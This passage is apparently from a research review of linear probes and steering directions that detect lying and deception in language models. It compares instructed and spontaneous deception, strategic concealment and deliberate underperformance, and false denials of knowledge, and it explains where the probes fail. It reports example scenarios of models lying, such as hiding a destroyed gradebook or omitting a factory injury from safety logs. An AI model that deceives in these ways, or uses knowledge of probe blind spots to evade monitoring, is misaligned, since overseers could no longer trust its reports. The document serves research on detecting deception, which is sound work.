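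A lie therefore combines a belief with a statement that conflicts with it, and perhaps an aim to deceive. A model with a single truth direction could still represent these parts separately, and might have no state that corresponds to lying. A truth direction would not be enough to detect lies, because some false statements, such as those in fiction, are not lies. Some lies are also false only about the speaker, as when a model says "I don't know" about something it does know.

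The hardest part of identifying a lie is verifying what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned the reply as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most of the families they found limited evidence of a contrary belief. If a probe doesn't detect a lie in one of these models, the model may not have been lying.

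### An honesty direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for honesty separately from truth. They found an honesty direction as follows:

1. Take a true statement from the collection that Azaria and Mitchell had assembled.
2. Place it after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest.
3. Cut the statement off after each successive token, and record the last activation in both versions.
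4. Subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which these differences are largest overall.

The direction was over 90 percent accurate at distinguishing which of the two instructions came before a new statement. Zou and colleagues then tried it on conversations where the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. In one, the model played a student who had secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. The dishonesty score rose when the model claimed a B+ instead of its real D−. But the score was also high for the words "too high that it would raise suspicion", where the model was only discussing a lie. It could also be high for hallucinations, which are mistakes rather than lies.

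Steering a model along the direction changed what it said. Subtracting the direction made a model place the world's highest mountain in the United States, and adding it made a model answer truthfully despite a prompt to lie. On TruthfulQA, a direction found in a similar way raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B-chat from 35.9 to 42.4 percent. Asking the model to be truthful did not help, so the direction's effect differs from that of an instruction.

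### What a probe can learn from instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on nearly the same pairs. They tested it on deception that serves a goal, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on this kind of deception, but sometimes flagged completely honest replies and often flagged fiction and role play. The original paper gave a detection rate of at least 96 percent with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and the rate fell to 73.2 percent when they corrected it. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

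This transfer is impressive because the probe's training data contained no lies. Both texts in a pair contain the same true statement, and the researchers left out its last five tokens, so the probe was trained mostly on tokens that come before the statement's claim is clear. The probe could learn only what the instruction changes in the model. That change might be an intention to deceive or a more general response to a setting that calls for dishonesty.

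Suppose, for example, that the first number in each activation is 1 if the prompt calls for dishonesty and −1 if it calls for honesty. The second number is 1 if the model represents its statement as false and −1 if it represents it as true. The training pairs differ only in the first number, so the difference of means is (2, 0). A probe along this direction perfectly separates true statements after an honest prompt, at (−1, −1), from false statements after a dishonest prompt, at (1, 1). But it gives true and false statements the same score if both follow the dishonest prompt, since they lie at (1, −1) and (1, 1).

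Von Klinski and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 3.3 70B. They first compared true answers the model gave as an ordinary assistant with false answers it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false answer followed it. For example, the true answer was "(13)" when the prompt required square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes trained on different data.

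| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
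| The same statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe behaves much as the toy model predicts. The Zou probe holds up better despite almost identical training data, so the method of computing a direction also matters. The last column shows a different problem. The first four probes all scored false statements that followed the rules as more truthful than true statements that broke them. Their training data had no cases in which only the false statement followed the rules.

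Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe themselves. For some of its questions, the prompt told the model to answer wrongly, and the researchers supplied a right and a wrong answer, each labelled by whether it was correct. These labels do not reverse with the instruction, unlike those Long and colleagues used for deceptive instructions. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the training data targeted that weakness, but the score on the character prompts is good evidence that one direction can register falsehood in quite different settings. However, the probe detects conflict with the model's usual view rather than lying specifically. Its labels class a flat-earther's sincere-sounding claims as lies, so it can't distinguish lying from playing a role.

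Success across subjects can be misleading for the same reason. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with only 12 facts per subject. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

### How many types of deception a model distinguishes

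Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different types of deception need different probes. They took 16 types from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and hoaxes, and wrote one honest and one dishonest instruction for each. They trained one probe per type on the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B, using the same facts for every probe, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

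A generic probe, whose instructions mentioned only honesty and deception, had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten datasets. It did best on a game in which the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false. It did worst on questions from the MASK benchmark in which a role pressures the model to lie about known facts. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on those questions. On average, the generic probe scored 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

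The 0.797 is inflated, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe using the scores they then reported. They checked the choices by splitting each dataset in half. In 45 percent of cases, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other half, compared with 6 percent for a random choice. On new data they generated for each type of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where random rankings would average 3, and beat the generic probe for 12. Targeted probes therefore have a real but inconsistent advantage when developers know what deception they are looking for.

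The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, although a white lie and a forgery are very different acts. Most of the others fell into two looser groups, and the counterfeit probe belonged to no group. The probes evidently distinguish fewer categories than the taxonomy does, so these results do not imply 16 representations.

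What the groups represent is less clear. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices, the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance and the facts only 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. But the texts in each pair differ only in their instructions, so a probe that detected some other effect of those instructions would give the same result.

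One of their examples supports this doubt. The model, prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would also explain an AUROC as low as 0.374, and it resembles the confusion between truth and obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

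### Instructed and spontaneous deception

In most real cases of concern, nobody has told the model to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and asked about it. The instructed prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. The spontaneous prompts instead gave it a reason to deceive. In one, the model compiled safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard had led to an injury, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. Another language model judged which replies were deceptive.

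Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The gap was much wider when the task was to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified 100 percent of instructed fabrications and 92 percent of instructed omissions, but those trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. These accuracies depend on cut-offs, so part of the failure may be a shift in scores between the two settings rather than a lack of information.

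Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made probes less likely to rely on features of the setting. The design of the data offers a simpler explanation. All the spontaneous prompts contained a temptation to deceive, whether or not the model did, so probes could learn little about the label from the prompt and had to use something about the reply. In the instructed data, the instruction predicts the label perfectly, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction, which is absent from the spontaneous prompts.

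Luikham also computed differences of means between deceptive and honest cases and used them for steering. The table shows the judge's deception ratings for replies to spontaneous prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Steering | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Add the instructed direction | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Add the spontaneous direction | 45.9 | 87.8 |
| Subtract the instructed direction | 1.3 | 17.4 |
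| Subtract the spontaneous direction | 3.6 | 14.0 |

The instructed direction changed replies to spontaneous prompts, and vice versa. Luikham concludes that instructed directions generally steer better. This holds for fabrication, but for omission the spontaneous direction had the larger effect on spontaneous prompts.

The best place to find a steering direction was the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply, yet probes barely detected spontaneous deception there, with an AUROC of 0.604. These results are compatible because, if scores are normally distributed, this AUROC means that the averages for deceptive and honest cases differ by only about 0.37 of the standard deviation within each group. That is too little to classify single prompts reliably, but averaging over many prompts can still reveal the direction of the difference. The activation before the reply may also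 contain something that makes deception more likely, while the activations during the reply reflect what the model has said.

Directions from the replies had a cosine similarity of 0.519 between the two settings for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. At the last prompt token, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008, where chance is about 0.011. Two almost perpendicular directions that can both cause deception may be two realisers of deception. The evidence is thin, though, because Luikham reports these cosines for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32. Both directions could also push the model into the same later state.

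Models can also learn to deceive through training, without any instruction or temptation in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the beliefs they denied. One model had learned that the user was female. It used feminine French word forms when translating the user's sentences, but denied knowing the user's gender. Three detectors, two of them probes, had median balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on lies and on honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts induced the lies. On the trained models, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fall could mean that the detectors relied on cues in prompts, or that training had created a different internal basis for lying.

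### False denials of knowledge

Some probes score lies as more honest than honest replies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on cases where a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.16. The researchers infer that the model represents false denials of knowledge and fabrications in opposite ways. No type of lie was consistently the best to train on, and a mixture of all three was never the best.

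The inference is doubtful, because the lies in this test are worded differently from the honest replies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) shows that in the data for Llama-3.3-70B, checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that gave low dishonesty scores to all cautious replies would therefore tend to rate the lies as less dishonest than the honest replies, whatever the model knew. This reversal can also depend on the layer. In Llama, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 but 0.936 at layer 40.

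Al Zami and colleagues removed the difference in wording by comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer." In Llama's case, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They tested two kinds of direction:

- **Persona directions** are the average activation when the model plays deceptive characters minus the average when it plays honest ones.
- **The knowledge direction** comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put the same denials after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones.

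They compared both with 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5 percent of random directions exceeded. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers had to assemble similar sets of replies themselves, and for Gemma the replies shared only an opening sentence.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
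| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beats the limit clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials were still responses to different questions, so the direction may partly detect topic or difficulty. The persona directions mostly do no better than random ones. In Llama, a persona direction built from characters who feign ignorance flagged 88 percent of false denials and 95 percent of honest ones, so it was detecting denial rather than lying.

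However, a persona direction in Llama transferred much better across several kinds of lie than probes trained on a single dataset (average AUROC 0.916 versus 0.732). At least for lies about knowledge, these results fit a combination of two signals, one reflecting whether the model knows the answer and the other reflecting how it replies. Neither signal alone shows that the model is lying, since it may give an answer it knows or truthfully say that it doesn't know.

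### Several acts, several realisers or a misleading setting

Probes for lying and deception may transfer so unevenly for any of three reasons. Deception may be several kinds of act, it may be one kind that networks implement in several ways, or the probes may have learned to detect the instruction or setting rather than deception.

Deception includes several kinds of act. A reply can omit something important without fabricating anything, so fabrication and omission are different properties, and representing them along different directions would not be multiple realisation. This could explain some of the differences between Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, but it can't explain why a probe fails when researchers leave the false answers unchanged and only move the true ones to follow the same prompt as the false ones.

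The setting explains that failure, the advantage of training on spontaneous deception, the flagged Boeing answer and the reversals on false denials. This explanation has the most direct support, because performance across prompts improved when von Klinski and colleagues removed misleading cues from the training data. But it does not imply that removing those cues leaves a single direction for lying, and the direction that remained in their experiment was one for falsehood.

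There is little evidence so far for several realisers. Besides the perpendicular steering directions, the main candidate is sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues found that it resembles other falsehoods less in assistant models than in base models, but the user may simply have persuaded the model. Luikham's steering results are weak evidence against separate realisers for instructed and spontaneous deception, because a direction that the model used in only one of these settings should have little effect in the other.

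An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the kind of deception and the setting independently. Researchers would collect fabrications and omissions, each under instructions and under temptation. They would need both honest and deceptive replies to every prompt, so that a probe could not predict the label from the prompt alone. They would then train a probe on each of the four combinations and test it on the other three.

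| Explanation | Same kind of deception, new setting | New kind of deception, same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of act | Transfers | Fails |
| Several realisers, one for each setting | Fails | Transfers |
| Earlier probes detected the setting | Transfers | Transfers |

A failure in the first column would not establish several realisers, since probes can miss a shared direction. Researchers would also have to show that removing each probe's direction reduces deception in its own setting but not in the other. Luikham's spontaneous data already include the required honest and deceptive replies to similar prompts, and the near-perfect transfer from them to instructed deception fits the first and last rows. The instructed data do not meet this requirement, because every deceptive reply followed an instruction to deceive and every honest reply followed an instruction to be honest. They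 lack cases where the model is instructed to deceive but tells the truth anyway.
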